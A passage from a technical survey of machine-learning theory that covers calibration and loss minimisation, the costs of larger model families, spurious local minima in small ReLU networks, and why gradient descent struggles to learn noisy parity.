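A trained model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no remapping of its outputs lowers its expected loss. A remapping replaces each output v with another number, the same one for every input that received v. If the model is calibrated, a fraction v of the inputs with output v have the label, so v is already the best report for that group. If it is not, the label's frequency in some groups differs from v, and replacing v with that frequency lowers the loss in those groups. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan,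 Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) credits this characterisation to Foster and Vohra (1998), while Błasiok and colleagues say they know only of similar statements, including Foster and Vohra's.

A model can meet this condition while being far from the best possible one, as long as adjusting its outputs alone would not reduce the loss. A decision tree meets it easily because it sorts inputs into groups called leaves and gives each leaf one probability, so adjusting its outputs only changes those probabilities. A tree that minimises population loss over its leaf values is therefore calibrated, even if its leaves are crude.

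A neural network cannot represent every replacement rule, since some jump wildly from one output to the next. Błasiok and colleagues therefore proved an approximate version, using a measure called the smooth calibration error. It is the largest possible average of

(y − q) × w(q)

over weighting functions w that stay between −1 and 1 and never change faster than their argument. The more common expected calibration error has no such restriction on the weights, and it can jump. Suppose there are two inputs, one always positive and one always negative, and a model that outputs 0.5 for both. It is perfectly calibrated. If the outputs move to 0.51 and 0.49, in the right direction, the expected calibration error leaps from 0 to 0.49, while the smooth calibration error rises only to 0.005. The smooth error is small exactly when the model is near some perfectly calibrated one.

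For squared error, let G be the largest reduction in loss from adjusting each output by an amount that changes no faster than the output itself. Then

(smooth calibration error)² ≤ G ≤ 2 × smooth calibration error

For cross-entropy, the gentle adjustment applies to the logit instead, and may move it by at most 4. If G is the most that such an adjustment could reduce the cross-entropy, the smooth calibration error is at most √(G/2), so a G of at most 0.02 nats keeps the error at or below 0.1. The adjustment applies to logits because adjusting probabilities directly can save an unlimited amount of cross-entropy when outputs are near 0 and 1. For example, when the true probabilities are 0.1 and 0.9 and the outputs approach 0 and 1, that saving grows without limit while the smooth calibration error stays around 0.05.

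For the sigmoid fitted to the staircase, however, the smooth measure is only about 0.012, a tenth of the average gap of 0.12. The model is overconfident just below an output of 0.81 and underconfident just above it, and a weighting that changes gradually gives both errors nearly the same weight, so they mostly cancel. Błasiok and colleagues call this model severely miscalibrated, but it is close to calibrated by the measure in their own theorem.

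### Why a deep network might meet the condition

If the logit of a logistic regression is bent, for instance by flattening it near zero, the result is no longer a logistic regression, so training cannot reach it even if it would reduce the loss a lot. A deep network can bend its own logit with a little more depth. Błasiok and colleagues therefore argue that well-trained networks should nearly meet the condition that bending the logit does not reduce the loss, and they give three versions of the argument.

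One argument is that if another layer would noticeably lower the test loss, the people building the network would presumably have added it. Another is that gradient descent may find such a simple change on its own before training ends. The third is a proof about an idealised procedure that minimises squared error plus λ times a measure of complexity, such as depth. If any gentle adjustment of a model's outputs stays in the family and adds at most 1 to its complexity, then no such adjustment can lower the chosen model's loss by more than λ, because the procedure would have chosen the adjusted model instead. The chosen model's smooth calibration error is therefore at most √λ.

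Błasiok and colleagues describe the link to real networks as heuristic. Their argument also concerns the population loss, whereas training minimises the empirical loss. They say the image classifiers that Guo and colleagues tested were overconfident because those networks fitted small training sets completely, and so were close to optimal on the training loss but not on new images. But the ConvNeXt network that Hekler and colleagues tested does not fit well with the claim that builders keep improving a network until no easy gains remain, because a single temperature removed most of its calibration error. Regularisation and data augmentation may again be the reason, since a network trained with them does not minimise plain cross-entropy on images like those in the test.

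In a follow-up, *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on language models. They sampled many answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. A model can lower its loss by adjusting this confidence only if it can predict, before it starts writing, which answer it is likely to give. They therefore expected models that had only been pretrained to be calibrated when answering in a word or a sentence, but did not expect calibration after instruction tuning or when the model reasoned at length first. In tests on four sets of questions, with models of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, only the pretrained models with short answers were reliably calibrated.

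*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) uses a narrower form of the argument. It multiplies all probabilities above one threshold by a common factor and renormalises. If a factor other than 1 lowers the loss, the model is not at a local minimum, so a model family that can represent this rescaling should end up with little miscalibration at that threshold.

### Calibrated and still far from the truth

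A model can meet the condition and still be far from the posterior. Suppose the input is a patient's deviation from normal body temperature, uniformly distributed between −3 and 3 degrees. The risk of a complication is 0.9 when the deviation exceeds 1.5 degrees in either direction and 0.1 otherwise. The average risk is 0.5, and it is uncorrelated with the deviation because fever and hypothermia are equally dangerous. A constant output of 0.5 therefore satisfies both conditions for a minimum given above, and because the loss is convex, it is the best logistic model.

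Logistic regression therefore learns the constant predictor from the first section, which is perfectly calibrated but off by 0.4 on every patient. All of its excess loss is grouping loss. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado show that under cross-entropy the grouping loss is the mutual information between the input and the label, given the model's output. The grouping loss is zero in the staircase example because the output determines x.

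*Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) notes that a model can be calibrated and have perfect accuracy without recovering the true distribution. In a simpler example, where accuracy is the best possible but not perfect, two equally common kinds of input have true probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7. A model that outputs 0.8 for both is calibrated and always predicts the more likely label, but its probability is off by 0.1 on every input.

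A calibrated model can still rank inputs wrongly. Menon, Jiang and colleagues (2012), in *Predicting accurate probabilities with a ranking loss*, proved that a calibrated model that also ranks inputs as well as possible equals the true posterior. A perfect ranker's outputs rise strictly with the posterior, so inputs with the same output have the same posterior. Calibration then makes the output equal to that posterior.

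Isotonic regression uses this fact. It sorts held-out examples by the model's score and finds the non-decreasing sequence of probabilities that best fits their labels, averaging neighbours whenever they are out of order. In the staircase example, the posterior never falls as x rises, so with enough held-out data isotonic regression would turn the sigmoid into the staircase. It would not help in the patient example. Menon and colleagues warn that it can also overfit. If the highest-scoring held-out example is positive, it assigns a probability of 1 to every later input with a higher score. But Gopalan and colleagues proved that the standard algorithm for isotonic regression does nearly as well as the best non-decreasing adjustment for every bounded proper loss at once, so users don't need to know in advance which loss matters to them.

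### A different member is best for accuracy

The sigmoid closest to the posterior gave the best labels in the staircase example, but this does not always happen in a misspecified family. Suppose x is 1 for positive examples and −1 for negative ones, except that one record in ten is wrong, with x recorded as −20 for a positive example and 20 for a negative one. Classifying by the sign of x is right 90% of the time, and no other cut-off does better.

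Minimising cross-entropy gives a slope of −0.06, which has the wrong sign, so the model is right only 10% of the time. Each example affects the slope in proportion to its prediction error times the size of x. At a slope of zero, every error is 0.5, so the good records contribute 0.9 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.45 towards a positive slope and the bad ones contribute 0.1 × 20 × 0.5 = 1 towards a negative slope. A positive slope steep enough to give confident predictions at x = 1 would make the model extremely confident in the wrong label for the bad records. The fitted model is barely better than a constant prediction of 0.5, with a loss of 0.678 against 0.693, but it is still the closest logistic model to the truth as measured by cross-entropy.

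Here no linear rule is right about every record, but minimising a loss can give poor weights even when the most accurate classifier of all is linear. *Some Robustness Properties of Label Cleaning* (2025) proves that, for any nonnegative loss, there is such a distribution of data on which the weights that minimise the loss are nearly at right angles to the most accurate ones. A classifier whose weights are at right angles to the correct ones has learned essentially nothing about the label. The paper also shows that collecting several labels per example and combining them can restore agreement between minimising the loss and maximising accuracy.

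Some guarantees hold for restricted families, but they include a term that measures how badly the family fits. *Linear-Core Surrogates* (2026) describes bounds showing that a model close to the family's best cross-entropy is also close to its best accuracy, up to a term called the minimizability gap. This gap is the amount by which the best single member's cross-entropy exceeds that of a hypothetical model that may use a different member at every input. It is never larger than the approximation error. On the staircase, some sigmoid comes arbitrarily close to the true probability at any one x, so the gap is the entire 0.078 nats. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) finds that when every input's label is certain, the gap vanishes only if the best member is flat on each side of the boundary, which a sigmoid with a finite slope never is.

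### What a larger family costs

One remedy is a model family that contains the staircase, such as one that divides the range from −3 to 3 into six bins of width one and fits a separate probability in each. The bin edges happen to line up with the steps, so the approximation error is zero. The four outer bins each contain only one kind of label, so the fit there is exact. With n training examples, the two middle bins each add about 1/(2n) to the excess loss. For 100 examples the total is about 0.01 nats, compared with at least 0.078 for logistic regression.

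Enlarging the family is easy with one input. With ten inputs, six bins per input would give 6¹⁰ cells, about 60 million, and most would contain no examples. Larger cells would each contain more examples, but the posterior would vary more within them.

If the posterior's slope is bounded, a single probability for a cell of side h is off by about h, which adds a squared error of about h². The cell contains about n × h^d of the n examples, where d is the number of inputs, so the estimated frequency has a variance of about 1/(n × h^d). The total is smallest when the two are about equal, at h = n^(−1/(d+2)), and the squared error is then about n^(−2/(d+2)). With ten inputs this is n^(−1/6), so halving the squared error takes 2⁶ = 64 times as much data.

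More generally, for a posterior with smoothness β (roughly, the number of bounded derivatives), the squared error falls like n^(−2β/(2β+d)). This is the minimax rate, meaning that no method can guarantee a faster one for all posteriors that smooth. *Minimax optimality of deep neural networks on dependent data via PAC-Bayes bounds* (2024) proves that deep networks attain this rate up to logarithmic factors.

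Convergence is slower still under cross-entropy. Zhang, Shi and Zhou (2023) proved in *Classification with Deep Neural Networks and Logistic Loss* that for two labels the best guaranteed excess loss falls like n^(−β/(β+d)), and that deep networks reach this rate up to logarithmic factors. *Nonparametric logistic regression with deep learning* (2024) has a matching result for more than two labels. The slower rate comes from places where the posterior is near 0 or 1. Giving probability h to a label that never occurs adds about h nats to the loss rather than h², and it takes about 1/h examples in a cell to distinguish a probability of h from zero. Setting n × h^d equal to 1/h gives h = n^(−1/(d+1)), which is the rate for β = 1.

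| Inputs | Smoothness β | Data needed to halve the squared error | Data needed to halve the excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.8 times | 4 times |
| 2 | 1 | 4 times | 8 times |
| 10 | 1 | 64 times | 2,048 times |
| 10 | 2 | 11 times | 64 times |
| 10 | 10 | 2.8 times | 4 times |

Doubling the data halves the estimation error of a logistic model with a fixed number of weights, in any number of dimensions.

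The slow rate for the excess loss persists even when the labels are easy to predict. Zhang and colleagues' lower bound uses only posteriors that stay a fixed distance from one half. If such a posterior is continuous, it cannot cross one half, so the same label is more likely for every input, and always predicting it is as accurate as possible. The lower bound on the excess loss is still of order n^(−β/(β+d)). By contrast, if the inputs also stay away from a reasonably smooth boundary between the labels, a network's excess error rate can fall like (log n)/n in any dimension.

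These are worst cases over all smooth posteriors, and real ones may have more structure. Zhang and colleagues consider posteriors built up in stages, where each stage combines only a few quantities from the stage before. For example, a photograph contains a cat if some part of it does, and whether a part contains a cat depends only on the pixels in that part. The rate then depends on how many quantities each stage combines, not on the total number of inputs. For first-order smoothness and two quantities at a time, halving the excess loss takes 8 times the data, even if the image has a million pixels. How closely real posteriors follow this pattern is an open question, and the argument that they do rests on plausibility.

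Without knowing the posterior, we cannot measure a model family's approximation error directly, but we can compare families from the training data alone with Akaike's information criterion. In nats per example, it adds d/n to the training loss of a model with d parameters. Half of this corrects for the training loss being too low by about d/(2n), and the other half is the expected estimation error. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* notes that the criterion works approximately even for misspecified models. But it assumes many examples per parameter, and the networks in Zhang and colleagues' theorem are far from meeting that condition. With ten inputs and first-order smoothness, their number of nonzero weights grows like n^(10/11), almost as fast as the number of examples.

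The theorem also bounds the logits by a limit that grows like log n, which rules out the divergence seen in separable data. It applies to the network that exactly minimises the empirical loss, but this loss is not convex for networks, so gradient descent may stop elsewhere.

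## Small neural networks that stop at local minima

Gradient descent starts from an initial set of weights and adjusts them to reduce the loss. In logistic regression, this leads towards the lowest possible loss from any starting point. In a network with a hidden layer (units between the input and the output), it can stop at a much higher loss. This can happen even with unlimited data and a model family that contains the true posterior, in which case all of the excess loss is optimisation error.

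### Minima, saddle points and flat regions

A critical point is a setting of the weights at which the loss has zero slope in every direction. It is a local minimum if no nearby setting has a lower loss, and a global minimum if no setting anywhere does. Researchers call a local minimum spurious, or bad, if it is not global. A saddle point is a critical point where the loss falls in some directions and rises in others, so a small change to the weights can let training resume. In a flat region the loss hardly changes over a range of weights, so gradient descent takes tiny steps or none.

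Every local minimum of a convex loss is a global minimum. On the straight line between two parameter settings, the loss never exceeds the linear interpolation between its values at the ends. If a point had a higher loss than the global minimum, the loss would therefore decrease immediately along the line from that point to the global minimum, so the point could not be a local minimum.

A hidden layer makes the loss non-convex because it multiplies weights together. Suppose the input x is 1 or −1 with equal chance, and the label is positive with probability 0.9 when x is 1 and 0.1 when x is −1. The true logit is then about 2.2x. A network with one linear hidden unit computes the logit v × w × x. It matches the true logit at v = w = 1.48 and at v = w = −1.48, where the loss is 0.325 nats, the entropy of the labels. At their midpoint, v = w = 0, the predicted probability is always 0.5 and the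 loss is 0.693, whereas a convex loss could not be higher at the midpoint than at both ends.

The midpoint in this example is only a saddle point, since raising both weights together lowers the loss. Larger networks have many more such pairs of settings, because swapping two hidden units along with their weights leaves every output unchanged.

### A single sigmoid unit

Logistic regression is a network with one sigmoid unit and no hidden layer. For an example with input x and predicted probability q, the second derivative of the cross-entropy along any direction u in weight space is q(1 − q)(u·x)². This is never negative, so the loss is convex. Auer, Herbster and Warmuth (1996), in *Exponentially many local minima for single neurons*, showed that if the same unit instead minimises the squared error (q − y)², n training examples with d features can produce ⌊n/d⌋^d local minima, so ten examples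 with two features can produce 25.

Their simplest case has one weight w, no constant, and two examples, x = 10 with target 0.55 and x = 0.7 with target 0.25. These targets also represent the fractions of positive labels in two equally large groups of inputs. The squared error has a minimum of 0.064 at w = 0.013 and another of 0.303 at w = −1.57. Gradient descent from w = −1 ends at the worse minimum, where the model gives the first group a probability of almost zero for a positive label. Cross-entropy has only one minimum on the same data, at w = 0.013.

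The extra minima appear because the squared error of a sigmoid unit cannot exceed 1. An example with a very large x affects the shape of the loss only for weights close to zero. For all other weights, the unit's output on that example is stuck at 0 or 1, so the example adds a constant to the loss. Adding such an example creates a new minimum near zero and leaves the old ones in place. Auer and colleagues repeat this step to get n minima with one feature, then give each of d features its own share of the examples, which multiplies the numbers of minima from each feature. The construction requires that no weights fit every target exactly. Otherwise, all the minima are equally good.

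Squared error also creates flat regions in the loss. If the label is positive and the logit is −10, the slope of the squared error with respect to the logit has a magnitude of about 0.0001, while the slope of the cross-entropy has a magnitude of almost 1, its maximum. Training with squared error therefore barely changes the weights in response to a confidently wrong prediction.

### A unit that is off for every input

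Cross-entropy does not protect a network with a hidden layer. Most modern networks use rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Take the example with x = ±1 again, and let the network compute

logit = b + v × max(0, wx + c)

The family is well-specified because setting w = 1, c = 0, v = 4.4 and b = −2.2 gives the true logits, 2.2 at x = 1 and −2.2 at x = −1.

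Suppose training starts at w = 1 and c = −2. The unit's input is then −1 or −3, so its output is zero for both values of x. Small changes to w or c leave the output at zero, and small changes to v have no effect because v multiplies zero. Only b has a nonzero gradient, and gradient descent adjusts it until the predicted probability equals the overall frequency of the positive label, which is 0.5. The loss stops at 0.693 nats, while the lowest possible loss is 0.325.

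This is a local minimum because the unit stays off for all nearby weights and b is already at its best value. The network has become the constant predictor from the first section, which is perfectly calibrated but wrong by 0.4 on every input. The randomness of stochastic gradient descent cannot help it escape, because the slope for w, c and v is zero on every example.

Here the failure is obvious because the network gets only half the labels right instead of 90%. When positive labels are rarer, accuracy can fail to reveal the problem. If the true probabilities were 0.4 and 0.02, the stuck network would output 0.21 for every input and always predict "negative", as would a classifier that used the true probabilities. Its accuracy would be the best possible, but its loss would be 0.13 nats higher than that classifier's.

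If w and c start as independent standard normal numbers, the unit is off for both inputs a quarter of the time. With five such units, the chance that all of them start off is about one in a thousand, which is one reason larger networks are easier to train. The bad minimum still exists in larger networks, though. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Loss Surface of Neural Networks for Binary Classification*, proved that on any data set, a ReLU network of any depth and width has a local minimum where its training error is at least the fraction of examples with the rarer label. They used a smoothed hinge loss, which stops penalising a prediction once it is right by a sufficient margin, but the example above shows that the same thing happens with cross-entropy.

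### Learning from a network of the same size

Networks can also get stuck while all their units are working. The best-known demonstration is *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (Safran and Shamir, 2017), in which one small network is trained to imitate another. The target network sums k ReLUs whose weight vectors have length 1 and are at right angles. The learner sums n ReLUs, so with n = k it can match the target exactly. The inputs are Gaussian, and the loss is half the mean squared difference between the two outputs.

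For Gaussian inputs this loss has an exact formula, so Safran and Shamir could run gradient descent directly on the population loss. The estimation error, the approximation error and the lowest possible loss are all zero.

The experiments covered every k from 1 to 20 and every n from k to 20, with 1,000 random starts for each pair. Each run continued until the gradient was nearly zero.

| Units in the target (k) | Runs stuck with k units | Runs stuck with k + 1 units |
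|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.3% | none |
| 8 | 12.6% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 34.6% | 0.1% |
| 12 | 58.5% | 0.3% |
| 15 | 80.3% | 10.1% |
| 18 | 90.0% | 36.9% |
| 19 | 93.4% | 49.1% |

With fewer than six units, no run got stuck at a local minimum, but with 20 units, 94% did. One extra unit helped a lot, although it helped less as the target grew. With two or more extra units, no run got stuck.

A computed slope near zero does not prove that a minimum exists, because the true slope may be tiny but nonzero. Safran and Shamir therefore used a computer-assisted proof. At each point where training stopped, they proved that the slope was close to zero and the curvature was positive in every direction, and they bounded how fast the curvature can change nearby. These bounds imply that the loss is higher everywhere on a small sphere around the point than at its centre, so the lowest point within the sphere lies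 strictly inside it and is a local minimum. The sphere's radius was always below 0.000002, and the loss cannot fall to zero over so short a distance, so the minimum is not global. They checked the bounds with arithmetic of guaranteed precision to rule out rounding errors.

For each pair of network sizes, the average loss at these local minima was between 0.016 and 0.038. For a target with 20 units, the best constant prediction has a loss of 3.41, so the stuck networks still reproduce about 99% of the variation in the target's output. If that output were a logit, the error would increase the cross-entropy by at most about 0.01 nats, far less than the 0.368 nats lost by the network whose only unit was off.

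This conversion only indicates the scale, because the experiment has no labels or noise and uses squared error instead of cross-entropy. A minimum of the squared error need not be a minimum of the cross-entropy.

### One unit pointing the wrong way

With six units, all three stuck runs ended at the same point, up to the order of the units. Five learner units almost matched five of the target's units. The sixth pointed away from the remaining target unit, and the other five each leaned slightly towards that target unit to compensate. Turning the sixth unit around would require undoing this correction, and every small step in that direction raises the loss.

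Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026), in *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*, showed that the minima in this problem form families according to how many units point the wrong way. Each family has its own loss, so training runs end at a few distinct loss levels. With 17 units in both networks, 13% of 10,000 runs reached the global minimum. Another 28% ended with one reversed unit, 29% with two and 19% with three.

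One extra unit removed the family of local minima with a single reversed unit, and 59% of runs reached the global minimum. With two extra units, 99.6% did. To see why, Huang and colleagues took a bad minimum, added an inactive unit and made small random changes to all the weights. The weights returned to the minimum in the original network but moved away from it in the wider one, because the new unit added a direction in which the loss decreased.

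The exact shares are uncertain. A separate comparison of optimisers in the same paper gives 64% and 77.5% for plain gradient descent with one and two extra units. Safran and Shamir found only 21% of runs stuck in the case where Huang and colleagues report that 41% fell short of the global minimum. But in both studies, a little extra width helps a lot.

Safran and Shamir conjectured that enough extra units might remove the bad minima. Huang and colleagues still found a few in networks with two extra units, where two or three units were reversed. They also showed that for high-dimensional inputs and small steps, stochastic gradient descent follows the same path as gradient descent on the exact loss, so learning from random examples does not remove the bad minima either.

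For some targets, no amount of width is enough. Zimmermann, Grillo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing spurious minima for planar features by skip connections*, constructed a target with three ReLUs and two inputs for which learners of every width from three upwards have a bad local minimum. They then removed the minima by changing the design. The output of a ReLU with input z is |z|/2 + z/2, so a sum of ReLUs is a sum of absolute values plus a linear function. Zimmermann and colleagues use this to split the loss into

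loss = error of the absolute-value part + (1/8) × |S − T|²

where S and T are the sums of the learner's and the target's weight vectors, each weighted by how strongly its unit counts in the output. The same weights have to make both terms small. A skip connection, which adds a learned linear function of the input directly to the output, can correct any mismatch between S and T, and only the absolute-value part remains for the hidden units.

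With the skip connection, no bad minima remain if the learner is at least as wide as the target. This result is again for squared error, and it covers targets whose weight vectors lie in a plane and networks whose units all add to the output. Zimmermann and colleagues checked the proofs with the proof assistant Lean.

### What is known for cross-entropy

The main results for cross-entropy show that bad local minima exist, but they don't show how often training ends at one. He, Wang and Tao (2020), in *Piecewise linear activations substantially shape the loss surfaces of neural networks*, proved that networks of any depth with ReLU-like units have infinitely many bad local minima under most common losses, including cross-entropy. They assume that no linear model fits the training data, that the examples are distinct, that every hidden layer is wider than the output layer, and that the slopes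 of the units meet a mild condition. *Small nonlinearities in activation functions create bad local minima in neural networks* (2018) had proved a similar result for one hidden layer and squared error.

Training can also stop at a local minimum when the hidden units are always on instead of always off. Suppose each hidden unit has a bias large enough to keep it on for every input. Each ReLU then passes on its input unchanged, so the network computes a linear logit, as logistic regression does. Small changes to the weights keep all the units on, so nearby networks are also logistic regressions. If the network matches the best logistic regression, no nearby network has a lower loss, and training stops there.

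A larger model can thus have the same error as logistic regression, but as optimisation error instead of approximation error. In the previous section, the best logistic model for patients with fever or hypothermia output 0.5 for everyone, which gave an approximation error of 0.368 nats. A network with a few ReLUs can come close to the true risks, but if all its units are on for every temperature, training can stop at the same constant. On the staircase, training can stop at the sigmoid with slope 1.447, whose loss is 0.078 nats above the floor.

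Unlimited data would not remove these minima. *On the Omnipresence of Spurious Local Minima* (2022) notes that its existence theorems also apply when the loss measures performance on new data, because the proofs do not depend on what the data are used for.

Liang and colleagues found that cross-entropy has no local minima when a network has enough smooth, upward-curving units and the positive and negative examples lie in different subspaces. Every critical point is then a saddle point. They also proved that, for any feedforward network and any data set with both labels, the network misclassifies at least one training example at every critical point of the cross-entropy. Once every example is classified correctly, larger logits lower the loss, so the logits of a network that escapes every bad minimum can keep growing without limit, as Soudry and colleagues described.

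### Does width solve the problem?

Depth alone does not create bad local minima. Kawaguchi (2016), in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*, proved that in deep linear networks, where every layer only computes weighted sums, every local minimum of the squared error is global and every other critical point is a saddle. Laurent and von Brecht (2017), in *Deep Linear Networks with Arbitrary Loss*, extended the result on minima to any convex differentiable loss, including cross-entropy, as long as no hidden layer is narrower than both the input and the output.

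Kawaguchi's theorem about deep linear networks is little help for getting accurate probabilities, because these networks can represent only what logistic regression can. Kawaguchi also extended the theorem to ReLU networks, but only by assuming that units turn on at random, independently of the input. In a real network the input determines which units are on, and the bad local minima come from units that are always on or always off.

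A second line of work concerns very wide networks. *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks* (2018) and *A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization* (2018) prove that gradient descent from random starting weights reaches a global minimum of the training loss if the network is wide enough, the first for one hidden layer and the second for deep networks. *Stochastic Gradient Descent Optimizes Over-parameterized Deep ReLU Networks* (Zou, Cao and colleagues, 2018) proves this for binary classification with a broad family of losses. In that proof, a very wide network can fit the data by moving its weights only slightly, and the shape of the loss near the starting point leads gradient descent to a global minimum.

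Ding, Li and Sun (2019), in *Sub-Optimal Local Minima Exist for Neural Networks with Almost All Non-Linear Activations*, point out that these theorems need at least on the order of N⁶ units for N training examples, or 10¹⁸ units for a thousand examples. They add that a network whose weights hardly change during training behaves almost like a linear model, and they cite numerical evidence that practical networks do not train this way.

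Ding and colleagues proved that for almost any set of at least three inputs with not too many features, and for smooth units such as sigmoids, some target outputs give the squared error a bad local minimum, however wide and deep the network is. This refuted an older theorem that a sigmoid network with one hidden layer has no bad minima once it has as many units as examples. Ding and colleagues had first tried to extend that theorem, and found the counterexample when their proof, which worked for one and two examples, failed at three. The targets in their general theorem are specially chosen, but for one hidden layer of sigmoid units and a single input feature, they found a whole range of targets that produce bad minima.

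The two sets of results are compatible because the theorems on very wide networks show that gradient descent avoids bad minima from a typical random start, while Ding and colleagues show that such minima exist somewhere. *The Global Landscape of Neural Networks* (2020), a survey, adds that wide networks can have bad minima but no bad valleys, meaning that from any point some path leads to the lowest loss without the loss ever rising. For cross-entropy, He and colleagues cite a result of this kind.

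The unit that is always off shows how weak this guarantee can be. As c increases from −2, with w = 1 and v positive, the loss stays at 0.693 until c reaches −1, then falls because the unit turns on for x = 1. No barrier separates the bad minimum from the good one, but the gradient is zero on the flat stretch, so gradient descent never gets from one to the other. The next section covers a related problem, in which training stalls on a plateau because the data give almost no gradient signal.

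*Adding One Neuron Can Eliminate All Bad Local Minima* (2018) adds an exponential unit to a classifier and proves that this unit is inactive at every local minimum, so the original network must be at a global minimum there. The theorem does not guarantee that training reaches any of these minima.

### Zero training loss is a different target

A wide network that reaches a global minimum has minimized only the training loss. *Generalization Error Bounds of Gradient Descent for Learning Over-parameterized Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) notes that a very wide network may have infinitely many global minima, not all of which do well on new data. When the labels are noisy, a network with zero training loss cannot match the true posterior, which has a training loss of about 0.325 nats if the labels are 90% predictable.

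A network that fits all its noisy labels can have a higher population loss than one that gets stuck. Suppose it predicts new labels at the same 90-to-10 frequencies as the data, like the interpolating networks of Nakkiran and Bansal. It then agrees with the actual label on 82% of new inputs, and if its confidence is always 0.999, its population loss is 1.24 nats. The network whose only unit was off has a loss of 0.693 nats, although it gets only half the labels right.

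Extra width therefore makes bad minima easier to avoid, which lowers the optimisation error in the predicted probabilities, but it also makes noisy labels easier to fit, which raises the estimation error unless training stops in time. Only the first effect could appear in Safran and Shamir's experiment, because training used the exact population loss and noiseless targets.

### Where large networks end up

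Large models have too many weights for anyone to find their global minimum, so recent work examines the region around the point where training stops. *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* (2026) compares language models trained for 20,480 steps with different batch sizes (the number of examples used to compute each step). Training with larger batches ended at a lower loss, in deeper basins, while training with smaller batches ended in wider, flatter basins. The paper attributes this to noise in the steps, which is greater with small batches and favours wide basins.

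The final loss of a language model therefore depends on how it was trained as well as on its data and size, so some of its excess loss is optimisation error. The comparison does not show how much, because every model took the same number of steps. Those with larger batches also processed more text, which may explain part of their advantage.

*Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) moves the weights of trained models in random directions and measures what the models can still do. Performance on a benchmark hardly changes up to a certain distance, after which the model quickly loses all its abilities. According to the paper, pretraining creates such a region of stable performance, or basin, for basic language skills.

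The floor of the basin is flat only when the benchmark scores generated answers as right or wrong. On benchmarks that use the probability the model gives to an answer, the loss changes smoothly with the weights. Two models in the same basin can therefore give the same answers with different probabilities, and their accuracy would not show which is closer to the true posterior.

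## Learning odd or even from noisy labels

The networks in the previous section stopped because no small change to the weights lowered the loss. Training can also stall when a lower loss is achievable but the data give almost no indication of which weights would achieve it. The standard example is learning the parity of some bits, which is whether the number of ones among them is odd or even.

Each input is a string of 30 random bits. The label depends on three of them, and the learner isn't given their positions. The label is positive if those three bits contain an odd number of ones and negative otherwise, except that noise flips each label with probability 0.1. The true probability of a positive label is therefore 0.9 for half the inputs and 0.1 for the other half, and the entropy of the label given the input is 0.325 nats.

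A small network can represent these probabilities exactly, so the approximation error is zero. As the number of ones among the three bits goes from 0 to 3, the true logit goes from −2.2 to 2.2, back to −2.2, then to 2.2. A few ReLUs that all add up the same three bits can produce this zigzag. Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, use one more ReLU than there are hidden bits, so four are enough here.

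### How many labels are enough

There are 4,060 ways to choose three positions out of 30, so identifying the right set takes log 4,060 = 8.3 nats of information. Each label carries at most 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368 nats about the set, so at least 23 labels are necessary. With 23, the best guess would still often be wrong. With 50, a program can try all 4,060 sets, keep the one that agrees with the most labels, and be right more than 99% of the time, because the right set agrees with about 45 of the 50 labels and a typical wrong set with about 25.

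The number of labels needed grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate sets, but the computation needed to try every set grows with the number of sets.

| Input bits | Hidden bits | Candidate sets | Minimum number of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3 | 4,060 | 23 |
| 30 | 15 | 155 million | 52 |
| 100 | 10 | 17 trillion | 83 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 2.6 × 10²³ | 147 |

Fifty labels are too few for gradient descent. A large network trained on them would almost certainly fit them all, including the flipped ones, without finding the hidden set. If its confidence on new inputs reached 0.999, its population loss would be about 3.5 nats, five times the loss of a model that always outputs 0.5.

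### No credit for being close

Suppose a model has found two of the three hidden bits. The third is still random, so the label is positive half the time whatever the first two are, and the best output based on those two is 0.5. More generally, the parity of any set except the right one has zero correlation with the label, even if the set contains all three hidden bits and a fourth. This is because two parities disagree when the bits that belong to only one of the two sets contain an odd number of ones, which happens exactly half the time for random bits.

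Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) point out in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* that all the wrong sets of input bits look alike to a learner that relies on correlations. Until it finds the right set, it can do no better than output 0.5 for every input, which gives a loss of 0.693 nats when the lowest possible is 0.325. With an unlimited supply of fresh examples, the whole difference is optimisation error.

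Gradient descent relies on correlations too. When a network outputs 0.5 for every input, the slope of the loss with respect to a weight is minus one half times the average of

(label, written as +1 or −1) × (change in the logit per unit change in the weight)

The second factor is some function of the 30 bits. Any such function is a weighted sum of parities, one for each possible set of bits, and only the term for the hidden set correlates with the label. The squared coefficients add up to the function's mean square. If that is 1, the squared coefficients of the 4,060 candidate sets average at most 1/4,060, so a typical coefficient is at most about 0.016. The flipped labels reduce the signal by a fifth, to about 0.0125. An average over m examples has a random error of about 1/√m, so it takes about 6,300 examples for the error to shrink to the size of the signal.

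*Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah, 2017) proves a general bound on how much the gradient depends on which function is the true target. Suppose the candidate target functions are uncorrelated with each other. Then, at any fixed setting of the weights, the variance of the gradient across the candidates is at most G² divided by the number of candidates, where G² bounds the mean squared size of the network's own derivatives. The bound covers squared error and cross-entropy, and it holds for every architecture, however deep or wide.

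In their experiment, the hidden set could be any subset of the input bits, and the labels had no noise. They trained a ReLU network with one hidden layer, ten times as wide as the input. Accuracy after a given number of steps fell as the inputs got longer, and at around 30 bits it stayed at chance. Thirty bits have about a billion subsets, and a typical one contains 15 bits. There are far fewer three-bit sets, so this failure is weak evidence about whether a network can learn those.

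### Statistical-query bounds

In Kearns's statistical-query model (1998), this argument becomes a lower bound on the work a learner must do. An algorithm in this model chooses a function of the input and the label, with values between −1 and 1, and receives the function's average over the whole distribution, correct to within a tolerance τ. It never sees individual examples. Gradient descent on the population loss fits this model because each step uses only averages.

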